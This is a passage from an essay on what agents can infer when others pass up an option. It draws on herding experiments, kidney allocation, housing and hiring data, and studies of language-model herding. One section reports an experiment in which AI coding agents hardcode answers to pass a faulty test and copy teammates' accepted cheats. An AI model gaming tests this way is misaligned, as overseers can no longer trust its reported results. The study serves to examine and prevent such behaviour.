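No computer can run this agent exactly, and an approximation may not be as safe. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent with an approximate predictor still hands over to the mentor at the right times, but also a counterexample in which doing so doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the bad event. Language models allow a much cruder form of pessimism. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a system generates several answers and lowers each one's score according to how unusual it is. This works if the unusual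 answers with high scores are mostly overrated, but an original and correct answer may be penalized too.

The case for a mentor is stronger when mistakes can't be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and aims for an agent whose overall chance is almost as high as its mentor's. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that have no mentor but may decline to act. These agents can learn safely by venturing only a little beyond what they know, but they have no safe way to begin if everything they meet is very unfamiliar.

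### What caution gives up, and how to get some of it back

The main objection is that all these designs avoid good unfamiliar options along with bad ones. The earlier evidence from the stock market suggests that neglected gains are often real.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, accepts part of this objection. It tells Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because failing to help has downsides too. But it generally holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones, just as people blame a financial adviser more for making bad investments unprompted than for making them on a client's orders. If an agent finds an uncontested option by itself, taking it will often be an unrequested action, so the higher standard would apply. However, that standard depends on whether anybody asked for the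 action, not on whether the action is unfamiliar.

An unsure agent can recover some of the lost gains by paying for an inspection, even an imperfect one. Suppose a company's purchasing agent finds a cheap supplier that nobody else uses. A good order would save $10,000, a defective one would cost $50,000, and the agent estimates a 30% chance of defects. Ordering would lose $8,000 on average, so without more information the agent should not order.

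A laboratory offers to test a sample. The test detects 90% of defective orders but fails 10% of good ones. If the agent orders only after a pass, it gains $10,000 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and loses $50,000 with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The average gain is $6,300 − $1,500 = $4,800, so the test is worth buying at any price below that. A perfect test would be worth $7,000.

The test's value falls quickly if the laboratory misses more defects. If it detected only 60% of them, the test would be worth $300. If it detected half, the test would be worth nothing, because a pass wouldn't change the decision. The chance of defects after a pass would be 19%, still above the 17% threshold for these stakes. Missed defects are a particular problem with hidden hazards, since inspectors usually test for faults they already know about and can miss others, such as the delayed block on selling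 some digital tokens.

The agent could also start with a small order. If it orders 5% of the full amount, uses it, and buys the rest only if it finds no defects, it makes $6,250 on average, which is more than it would make with the laboratory test even if the test were free. But this works only if the small order reveals the defects and the harm is proportional to the size of the order. Thomas Austin released only a dozen or two rabbits, and the harm they caused was far out of proportion to that number.

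Asking a person may be safer than either. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) let an agent ask about dangerous situations without visiting them. The agent first learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions. It then makes up sequences of behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It learns a reward function from the answers and acts on it only after the questions are over.

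The method makes up four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

- behaviour on which several copies of the learned reward function disagree;
- behaviour that the function rates very highly, in case it is wrong;
- behaviour that it rates very badly, to check that it has understood what is unsafe;
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

A second term in the calculation keeps the made-up behaviour realistic enough for the user to judge. Alice's robot could have used a method like this to show her a drive across lava and ask her opinion, but only if its model of the world included lava.

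In a simulated navigation task, the agent learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered one after training. Agents trained with older methods didn't learn to recognise any, and failed 75% of the time. However, the users were also simulated and always knew which states were unsafe, while a real user's answers can't reveal a hazard the user doesn't know about. The agent also learned how its environment worked by first acting at random, which could be dangerous outside a simulation. Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of safe expert behaviour instead, but these would show less about states the experts don't usually visit.

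## Do observers read silence correctly?

Advice to weigh exposure helps only an agent that can follow it. Cavatorta and colleagues tested how well people weigh exposure by having them play out the model described earlier, in which each person sees how many others have invested but not how many have declined.

The 195 players were mostly undergraduates at University College London, in groups of 3, 10 or 19. In each round, a computer made a project good or bad with equal probability and gave each player a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Players earned £7 for investing in a good project or declining a bad one, if the round counted towards their pay. Before learning their signals, they filled in a table with what they would do with a good or a bad signal after each possible number of investments. The computer then drew the order and the signals and carried out their instructions.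 This kept players from guessing their place in the order from how long they had waited.

In theory, a player with a good signal should always invest, even if nobody else has.

| | Group of 3 | Group of 10 | Group of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined with a good signal after seeing no investments | 29% | 54% | 59% |
| Overall rate of investment, in theory | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Overall rate of investment, in the laboratory | 47% | 40% | 37% |
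| Correct decisions, in theory | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Correct decisions, in the laboratory | 66% | 61% | 63% |

In the larger groups, players who had a good signal and saw no investments declined more than half the time. Players would have done better to ignore one another and always follow their own signals, which would have made them right 70% of the time. Most of the extra mistakes were false alarms. In groups of nineteen, players passed up 51% of the good investments, compared with a theoretical 16%, but took only 24% of the bad ones, compared with a theoretical 34%.

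Fear of losing money is an unlikely explanation. Declining was no safer than investing, because either choice earned £7 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. The instructions also avoided the word "investing" and asked players to predict whether the project was good or bad. Practice made little difference. Groups of three played 30 rounds. When players had a good signal and no one ahead of them had invested, they invested 68% of the time in the first 15 rounds and 71% overall.

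### How much the mistake cost

In theory, this mistake should hardly matter in a large group, because a good signal and a lack of investments almost cancel out. In a group of ten where everybody else follows their signals, declining costs about 10 pence on average.

But many of the other players also declined despite having good signals, so a lack of investments was weaker evidence against the project than it would be in theory. Using the choices players actually made, Cavatorta and colleagues calculated that the odds in this situation were 1.63 to 1 in favour of the project, a 62% chance that it was good. At those odds, declining cost £1.68.

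| Size of group | Chance that the project is good, in theory | Chance in the laboratory | Average cost of declining, in theory | Average cost in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.7% | 63.8% | £1.36 | £1.93 |
| 10 | 50.7% | 62.0% | £0.10 | £1.68 |
| 19 | 50.03% | 58.5% | less than £0.01 | £1.19 |

A player in a larger group who expected the others to follow their signals would have been almost indifferent about investing, and the investment rates of 46% and 41% are close to 50%. So part of the mistake may have been misjudging the other players, not getting the arithmetic wrong. When people hold back, those who come after them see more silence. At the rates in the experiment, the first investment in a good project would come from about the third person on average, instead of the first or second.

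Cavatorta and colleagues also fitted a model in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it costs them. Even after allowing for these costs, they found that players in larger groups behaved less rationally. Their estimates imply that players treated a good signal, which was right 70% of the time, as if it were right about 68% of the time in groups of three and about 55% of the time in groups of ten.

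A tendency to imitate doesn't fully explain this. Given how people actually played, a player in a group of nineteen should have ignored a bad signal and invested after seeing six investments, but players in that situation invested only 34% of the time. Earlier experiments in which every choice was visible had mostly found that people rely too much on their own signals, and players here did the same when their signals were bad. They may have compared the number of investments with the size of the whole group, forgetting that many members might not have had a turn yet. The experiment didn't test this, but it would explain why seeing no investments discouraged people more in a larger group.

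The same caution could be sensible where a bad option does more harm. If a project has a 62% chance of being good, an agent should decline it when a bad project would lose more than about 1.6 times what a good one would earn. Players who brought habits of caution from riskier settings into the laboratory would have made these same mistakes.

### Kidneys that other patients have refused

Outside the laboratory, researchers have looked for cases where people can see or guess that others have refused something. In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) studied kidneys from dead donors in the United States. The allocation system offers each kidney in turn to compatible patients in the area, ranked mostly by how long they have waited. When the twentieth patient is offered a kidney, she knows that nineteen others have refused it, but confidentiality rules prevent her from learning why.

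Zhang analysed 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in Texas about 275 kidneys that somebody eventually accepted. Patients accepted 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in its queue.

The first evidence comes from 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from one donor. On average, one kidney went to the 30th patient in the queue and the other to the 45th. Zhang suggests that early refusals, perhaps by patients who were briefly unavailable, had put later patients off the second kidney. But this comparison is weak, because Zhang always put the kidney that was accepted earlier in the first group, so some gap was inevitable. The actual gap was 15 places. If every patient had accepted with the same 2.9% probability, regardless of what earlier patients had done, the average gap would have been larger, at about 22 places, even in a queue that ended at the 77th patient, the last to accept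 a kidney in these data.

In a second test, Zhang compared all the decisions, adjusting for the recorded features of the patient and the kidney, including how long the kidney had been on ice. Each earlier refusal was associated with about 1.4% lower odds of acceptance. Thirty refusals would correspond to odds about a third lower.

However, the doctors may have seen a defect that the data didn't record, so Zhang compared two models. In one, every patient knows the kidney's hidden quality. In the other, each patient has only a private signal, such as a doctor's opinion, and learns from earlier refusals. A defect that everybody can see should put off the first patient as much as the fortieth, while learning should make later patients more reluctant. Each patient's place in the queue also varies between kidneys, which helps to separate the effect of the queue from the patient's own standards.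 The learning model fitted the data clearly better, although this result depends on the mathematical form Zhang assumed for the hidden quality and the signals.

In the learning model, how much a refusal reveals about a kidney depends on who refused it. Patients near the front of the queue will probably get another offer soon, so they can be choosy, and their refusals are weak evidence that the kidney is bad. A refusal by a patient whose tissue perfectly matches the donor's is much stronger evidence. Refusals near the end of the queue are also less informative, because those patients were partly reacting to earlier refusals.

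Zhang then simulated 10,000 kidneys to see how patients would fare with different information. A decision counts as wrong if the patient would not have made it knowing the kidney's true quality.

| What patients know besides their own signals | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Total value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier patients' judgments | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| That earlier patients refused | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
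| Earlier patients' signals | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

The percentages are shares of all decisions, and the last column uses the model's own units. Patients who learned from refusals wrongly turned down more than twice as many kidneys as patients who ignored refusals. But they also avoided most of the bad kidneys and were better off overall. Patients who knew what earlier patients' doctors thought did better still, almost as well as patients who knew the kidney's true quality, whose total was 102.6.

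Zhang's model can't show whether real patients infer too much from refusals, because it assumes they apply Bayes' rule correctly. The simulated patients reason well but still refuse good kidneys because they lack information. If real patients resemble the laboratory players, they may refuse even more good kidneys than the simulated patients do.

### Houses that have not sold

A house that has been for sale for a long time may have a flaw that earlier visitors noticed, but it may also have been too expensive, or few buyers may have been looking. Sellers in Massachusetts used to hide long waits by withdrawing a house from the estate agents' database and immediately listing it again, which reset its count of days on the market to zero. In April 2006 the database began to show the full total. One house had been listed four times over 20 months before it sold. Buyers could see that it had been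 on the market for 625 days, rather than the 225 that the old rule would have shown.

Tucker, Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *Days on Market and Home Sales*, used this change to separate what buyers inferred from what the houses were actually like. Neighbouring Rhode Island kept the old rule, so they compared sales in twenty towns near the border. The most useful houses were those already for sale when the rule changed, because their sellers had set the original asking prices without expecting the change. The houses were the same as before, but the average days on market shown to buyers in Massachusetts rose from 125 to 211.

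These Massachusetts houses sold for about $16,000 (roughly 5%) less than they would have if their prices had followed Rhode Island's. Houses with above-average counts sold for about $32,000 less than similar houses across the border. Two other ways of matching the houses put the difference at about $27,000 and $20,000.

Tucker and colleagues found that the count mattered mainly in towns with older houses or a higher risk of flooding, where buyers had more reason to worry about hidden defects. If buyers were simply paying more attention to new listings, which some websites show first, the count should have mattered about equally everywhere.

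It also mattered more where houses usually sold quickly. In those towns, a count one standard deviation above average lowered the price by about $33,000. In slower towns, the drop was only about $1,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So buyers seem to have roughly accounted for exposure, treating a long wait as a warning mainly where many people were buying.

It is harder to say whether buyers overreacted. If all of them had known that relisting a house reset its count, they would already have distrusted every low count. Accurate counts should then have raised the prices of houses that were really new to the market about as much as they lowered the prices of the others. But the third of houses with the lowest counts gained about $15,000, while the third with the highest lost about $22,000, and the gain was less certain statistically. Tucker and colleagues also sent a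 survey to about 4,100 owners of these houses, and only 27 of the 43 who replied knew that relisting reset the count. With so few replies, the answers may not be typical, but they suggest that the old counts had fooled some buyers. Part of the fall in prices may therefore have corrected earlier overpayment. The study measured prices and not defects, so it can't show how much of the fall was justified.

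Sellers responded to the new rule as if buyers drew conclusions from delay. Massachusetts sellers who listed a house after the change asked about $16,000 less than before, relative to Rhode Island, which would help them sell before the count grew. But in towns where buyers could look up a house's earlier asking prices, sellers asked slightly more than before. Buyers who can see that the asking price was high have an innocent explanation for a slow sale. Final sale prices for houses listed after the change fell by only about $6,000, which could have been due to chance.

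### Applicants whom nobody has hired

Employers face the same problem when an applicant has been out of work for a long time. Researchers can't determine what employers infer from this by comparing real applicants, because people who have been unemployed for longer may differ in ways that employers can see and researchers can't. Several teams have therefore sent employers fictitious applications.

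Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to about 3,000 employers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned each applicant either a current job or a period of unemployment lasting 1 to 36 months. About 7% of applicants unemployed for one month heard back, compared with about 4% of those unemployed for eight months. After eight months, further unemployment made almost no difference.

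Since chance alone decided the length of unemployment, the employers must have been reacting to the gap itself. But they could have had several reasons. They may have thought that other employers had found something wrong with the applicant, or that the applicant's skills had faded.

Kroft and colleagues found that long unemployment hurt applicants more in cities where jobs were plentiful, which favours the first explanation. Suppose that, in a city with many jobs, a capable applicant has a 30% chance of being hired each month and a weak one has a 15% chance. The weak applicant is then about 4.7 times as likely to go eight months without a job. In a city with few jobs, where the chances are 10% and 5%, the ratio falls to 1.5. An employer who understands this will hold a long gap against an applicant mainly where jobs are easy to find. Fading skills wouldn't readily explain the difference,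 because skills fade in both cities.

*Nonemployment stigma as rational herding* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2008) found a much larger effect in Switzerland, using 628 applications. Applicants who had been out of work for two and a half years were almost 50 percentage points less likely to get an interview than applicants with jobs. Oberholzer-Gee also surveyed employers and concluded that the effect came partly from their beliefs about productivity and partly from rational herding, in which employers follow the judgment they think other employers have made.

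The Swedish experiment *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?* suggests that employers distinguish between kinds of employment gap. They penalised applicants for a current spell of unemployment of nine months or more, but not for a short current spell, or for a long past one if the applicant had worked since. This is reasonable if everybody needs some time to find a job, and if a later employer's decision to hire is stronger evidence about the applicant than the earlier refusals.

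However, Farber and colleagues, and separately Nunley and colleagues, ran similar experiments in the United States and did not find the same decline. Differences between the experiments make it hard to tell why. Perhaps some employers don't notice the gap. Kroft and colleagues checked this by showing résumés to business students, who remembered the length of unemployment about as well as they remembered education and experience. But students in a survey may read more carefully than a busy recruiter.

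### Whether people infer the right amount

Of these studies, only the laboratory experiment had a known correct inference, and its participants inferred too much from silence. House buyers and employers adjusted for exposure in the right direction, though the size of the adjustment is uncertain. Their task was also easier, because a buyer can find out how quickly houses sell in a town, while the laboratory players had to work out how many people had already had a turn. An agent that can't count its predecessors could start, like a buyer, by asking how long good options of the same kind usually stay available.

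Jarosch and Pilossoph (2019) argue in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate* that employers' caution about long gaps excludes few people who would have been hired. In their model, applicants who lose interviews because of long unemployment would rarely have got the job anyway, so a large drop in interviews only modestly reduces a person's chance of finding work. But the model assumes that employers hold correct beliefs about applicants, so it shows that the drop in interviews could be mostly harmless without showing that real employers judge correctly.

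Lalive and colleagues (2025), in *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job*, studied real applications instead. They used records of 600,000 applications by 15,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, who had to write down every application they made and whether it led to an interview and then a job offer. People who had been unemployed for longer got fewer interviews, but their interviews were more likely to lead to an offer. This could mean that employers are too strict with the long-term unemployed when choosing whom to interview. If employers discounted long unemployment correctly, and every interview cost them the same, the weakest applicant they were willing to interview should have had about the same chance of an offer after twelve months out of work as after one. However, the records give the average chance for everybody who got an interview, not the chance for the weakest. The average could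 be higher just because the few long-term unemployed people who got interviews were exceptionally good.

A similar test for kidneys would compare patients who accepted a kidney after many others had refused it with comparable patients who refused it and kept waiting. Transplant results alone wouldn't show whether accepting was the right choice, because the alternative is at least 9 to 12 hours of dialysis a week until another offer comes. A kidney may be the best that the thirty-first patient will get, even if the first thirty were right to refuse it because they could expect a better one soon.

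## Did the others judge for themselves?

An agent can interpret each abstention correctly and still misjudge how much evidence several of them provide together. In the opening example, five abstentions meant a 52% chance of a hazard if they were independent, but only 15% if the last four agents had copied the first. An agent that stood to lose five times what it could gain should therefore avoid the option in the first case and take it in the second.

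Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the last four predecessors copies the one before with probability *c*, and otherwise judges the option alone. Someone who comes after an abstainer then leaves a safe option with probability 0.6 + 0.4*c* and a hazardous one with probability 0.95 + 0.05*c*. The likelihood ratio for five abstentions is:

(0.95 ÷ 0.6) × [(0.95 + 0.05*c*) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*c*)]⁴

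| Chance that each later predecessor copied | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hazard | Independent abstentions of equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 52.5% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 28.0% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 16.9% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15.0% | 1 |

Moderate copying weakens the warning but does not change the decision. With these stakes, the agent should take the option only if *c* is above about 0.91.

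The agent often can't tell whether its predecessors copied. Suppose it thinks two cases are equally likely: the last four copied the first, or all five judged for themselves. Five abstentions have a probability of 64% if they copied and 15% if they didn't, so seeing five raises the chance of copying from 50% to 81%. The chance of a hazard is then 22%, which is still too high for the agent to take the option.

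### How much people copy

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the first experiment to produce cascades. Participants took turns seeing a private draw from an urn and announcing which of two urns they thought it came from, and they earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw.

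But people copy less often than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. To be right as often as possible, a player should go against their own signal whenever it is more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed mostly the same data, more than 30,000 decisions, in a comment on that paper. They objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that occurred, although the players had been told the true figure. With the true figures, they estimated the tipping point at about 1.6 to 1. They found that players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with Weizsäcker's estimate of 44%. The players earned 87% of what the best choices would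 have paid, so their mistakes cost them fairly little.

This stubbornness makes human crowds more informative than the cascade model suggests. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, and a run of rejections has made it rational for everybody to reject. If 40% of people with a good signal adopt anyway, the next person rejects with probability 0.88 if the option is bad and 0.72 if it is good. Each further rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, compared with 1 in a strict cascade and 2.33 if everyone judged alone. About four of these rejections provide as much evidence as one independent rejection.

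### Whether people allow for copying

*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested whether people notice that earlier choices repeat one another. Each player received a private number and had to enter the sum of that number and all earlier players' private numbers. Players could see earlier entries but not earlier players' private numbers.

When players moved one at a time, each only had to add his own number to the previous entry, which should already have included all the earlier numbers. Three quarters did this. The rest mostly counted early numbers more than once, but players still earned 76% of the maximum, more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring one another.

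When four players moved at once, the task required subtraction. Suppose the four first-round numbers add up to 10. Each second-round player adds 10 to his own number and enters the sum. If the second-round players' own numbers add up to 2, their entries add up to 42, because all four include the same 10. A third-round player therefore has to subtract 30, three times the first-round total, to get the correct 12 before adding his own number.

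Players did this kind of subtraction in only about 35% of third-round choices, and they did worse in later rounds. Most games ended with entries about ten times too extreme, and players would have earned far more by entering their own numbers and ignoring everyone else's. An agent that counts every abstention in full makes the same mistake, because it counts the first predecessor's judgment again each time someone copies it.

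Eyster and colleagues also give an example of how to find fresh evidence among copied opinions. If yesterday's reports on an asset were all great and today's analyst has read them, a merely good report from that analyst is bad news. Similarly, a predecessor who hesitated over an option that everyone before him had rejected outright probably had some private evidence in its favour.

Adding people to a group may not help if they can see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the colour of an urn 20 times. After each guess, they saw a new draw that matched the urn's colour 60% of the time. People who could also see seven others' guesses, but not their draws, were right more often in round 13 than people working alone were in round 20. However, groups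 of eight learned no faster than groups of four. Larger groups did better only when everyone's draws were public.

Copying helped people who had trouble using their own evidence. In some groups, everyone could see every draw, so other people's guesses contained no extra information. Participants who also saw the guesses were right about 5% more often than those who saw only the draws. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were almost evenly split and the majority colour was hard to make out. An agent should therefore expect more copying among its predecessors when an option is hard to judge.

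### Language models and popularity counts

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab study, in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into several separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Songs with early leads tended to extend them, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds.

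Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. The agent chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose independently. Each model also had eight worlds of 720 agents who saw the number of earlier recommendations beside titles in random order, and eight more worlds of 720 who saw these counts with the most recommended songs listed first. That made 168,480 agents in all.

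All 13 models followed the counts. Hashemi and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the songs' shares of recommendations departed from their shares in the independent world. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as among people when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when the popular songs came first. These ratios overstate the contrast, because the KL divergence grows faster than the shares move. For two songs that would each get half the recommendations independently, going from a 60–40 split to a 79–21 split increases the divergence ninefold.

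Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to independent judgment. When popular songs came first, the other models departed from it 3.2 times as far. GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability test also tended to depart less, with a correlation of −0.85 in worlds where songs were ordered by popularity and −0.55 in the others.

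In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads also matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. Among the language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero when popular songs came first. For every model, the first 30 agents' choices in those worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Hashemi and colleagues found that even the less susceptible models didn't reliably move back toward the songs' independent appeal, although they might have in a longer experiment.

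A song could have few recommendations because few agents had read it, rather than because many had rejected it. Agents could recommend only the four songs they had chosen to read. If they had spread their choices evenly, 720 agents would have read each song about 60 times. But when agents prefer titles with high recommendation counts, a good song can go almost unread. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the departures but did not eliminate them.

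The comparison with people is rough. People listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded them, while the models read computer-generated lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to try, and in one of the two human experiments they saw a grid instead of a list. Even without counts, people strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, and most models did not. Some of what looks like human herding may therefore only be a habit of starting at the top, so the gap may be even larger than it looks. Nobody has yet run the new version with human participants.

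### Models that trust their own signal

An experiment at the US Federal Reserve found the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading game that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and could see earlier trades.

| | Four language models | Finance professionals |
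|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the game. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee concluded that the models relied too much on their own signals, since earlier trades can reveal what other traders know. They then gave the models advice on maximising profit. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models began to join profitable cascades but still missed most of them. They also joined more of the unprofitable ones.

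The agents' own evidence may explain why the two experiments differ. A trader had a definite signal about a value that was objectively high or low, but an agent choosing songs had only an invented taste in music and a list of titles. Agranov and colleagues' participants also relied on others mainly when their own evidence was weak, and Hashemi and colleagues cite a study in which language models conformed more when they were less certain. If this explanation is right, an agent should be more confident that other models judged independently when each had clear evidence of its own.

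But small changes in presentation also affect the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for a signal of high value and green for low, the models made very few rational decisions. The four models they tested are also old; the newest dates from early 2025. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites their result alongside another experiment, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. Nobody has tested which behaviour is more common in live markets.

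Some herding results may come from how researchers set up their simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies of groups of language models and found that 91% broke at least one of six rules for a valid simulation. When the auditors repeated five experiments under stricter rules, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed. They criticise herding studies that only tell one model something like "10 others chose A", because that model has no group to react to.

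That criticism doesn't apply to Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, where the counts came from other agents' actual choices. But the audit also found that recent models could identify what an experiment was testing in 65% of cases. The song and trading experiments both copy published studies, so some models may have recognised them and acted as the studies seemed to require. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with people than for the finding that the models followed one another's recommendations.

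### When a choice shows what is allowed

Other agents' choices can also suggest what an agent is permitted to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that gave the answer needed to pass. Cheating was therefore an option that looked valuable but that honest agents left alone.

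Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

The agents may have copied because the record showed that cheating was allowed, or because it showed them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, agents worked alone and had no cheat to copy. Thirty of 68 cheated when told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with four of 68 who were not told this. On the other hand, most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty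 test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Silent restraint had little effect and could even increase cheating. Agents with an empty record never cheated, but those who saw six teammates submit honest code and fail cheated 14% of the time. The teammates' failures had shown that honest code didn't pass. Explicit warnings worked much better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning about the faulty test and the rule, and two did after a second warning. An agent that abstains because it sees a danger can therefore help later agents more by recording its reason than by abstaining silently.

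Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A later agent who saw several neighbours use the cheat might think each had independently judged it acceptable, when it had spread from a single source. The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how readily agents would copy other forbidden actions.

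### How to discount copied abstentions

Eyster and Rabin (2013) prove in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* that a rational person who never subtracts repeated information can, in essence, imitate at most one of several predecessors who share it. An agent that doesn't know who influenced whom could likewise treat a group that shared information as a single predecessor.

An agent that knows which predecessors could see others' choices can weight their abstentions more precisely. It can give full weight to an abstention by someone who saw nobody else's choice, and perhaps a quarter of that weight to one by someone who had already seen a run of abstentions, as in the calculation from the laboratory data. An abstention by someone who had watched others take the option also deserves full weight, because that person went against the crowd.

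Telling a language model to ignore its peers is a cruder solution. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models in which methods that made a model better at resisting wrong peers generally made it worse at learning from correct ones.

Copies of the same model can also agree without seeing one another's choices, because copies given the same instructions and information draw their answers from the same distribution. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that consensus among such copies can reflect only the model's bias.

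Suppose the five predecessors are copies of one model. Each still has a 0.5 chance of noticing the option, independently of the others, but all that notice it make the same decision. The probability that they decide to take it is 0.8 if it is safe and 0.1 if it is hazardous. With *n* copies, the probability that all of them leave the option is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ if it is safe and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ if it is hazardous.

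| Number of abstentions | Chance of a hazard if all judged independently | If all were copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33.3% |

More copies make it more likely that at least one noticed the option, but they don't make the verdict more reliable. No number of abstaining copies can raise the chance of a hazard above one in three. After five have abstained, the chance is 31%, and one abstention by an independent predecessor would raise it to 41%. Real copies don't always give the same answer, so their abstentions would usually be somewhat stronger evidence than this.

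The agent may be another copy of that model. If it wants to take the option, and the copies all reason exactly as it does, then those that didn't take it either never noticed it or had different information. If they never noticed it, their abstentions don't change the chance of a hazard, which stays at 10%. If they had different information, even one abstention could be a serious warning. The agent can find out which is true by comparing its instructions and files with theirs.

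## Does abstention reveal danger or something else?

Even predecessors who noticed an option and judged it for themselves may have passed it up for reasons unrelated to danger. As the opening example showed, five abstentions can be a serious warning if the predecessors wanted what the agent wants, but hardly any warning if they mostly wanted something else. An agent that sees only what others did has to work out whether they wanted the same thing.

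Researchers in robotics have studied this problem most closely, under the name of inverse constraint learning. A constraint is a rule or limit that forbids certain states or actions, whatever their reward. The learning system is usually given a record of how other agents, called demonstrators, behaved and what they were trying to achieve. If the demonstrators passed up an option that would have served their aims better, the system searches for a constraint that would explain why.

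### Which omissions are informative

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general driving model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. A particular car might never go above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, or never accelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared because its engine is too weak. Their method starts with the general model and infers the missing limits from recorded behaviour.

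It assumes that demonstrators seek reward but are somewhat erratic, so that better courses of action are more likely but none is impossible:

chance of a course of action = e^(its reward) ÷ sum of e^(reward) over every course the constraints allow

Adding a constraint removes some courses from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The method therefore searches for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

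Suppose three routes lead over a hill, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and walkers choose each open route with probability proportional to e^reward. The values of e^reward are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so a walker takes the best route 66.5% of the time if all three are open. The chance that ten independent walkers all avoid it is then 0.335¹⁰, or about 0.00002. If the best route is closed to walkers, all ten will avoid it. The table shows what an agent should conclude about each route if it starts with a 10% suspicion that the route is closed.

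| Route that all ten avoid | Share who would take it if open | Chance that all ten avoid it if open | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 3 | 66.5% | 0.00002 | 57,000 | 99.98% |
| Reward 2 | 24.5% | 0.06 | 17 | 65% |
| Reward 1 | 9.0% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 22% |

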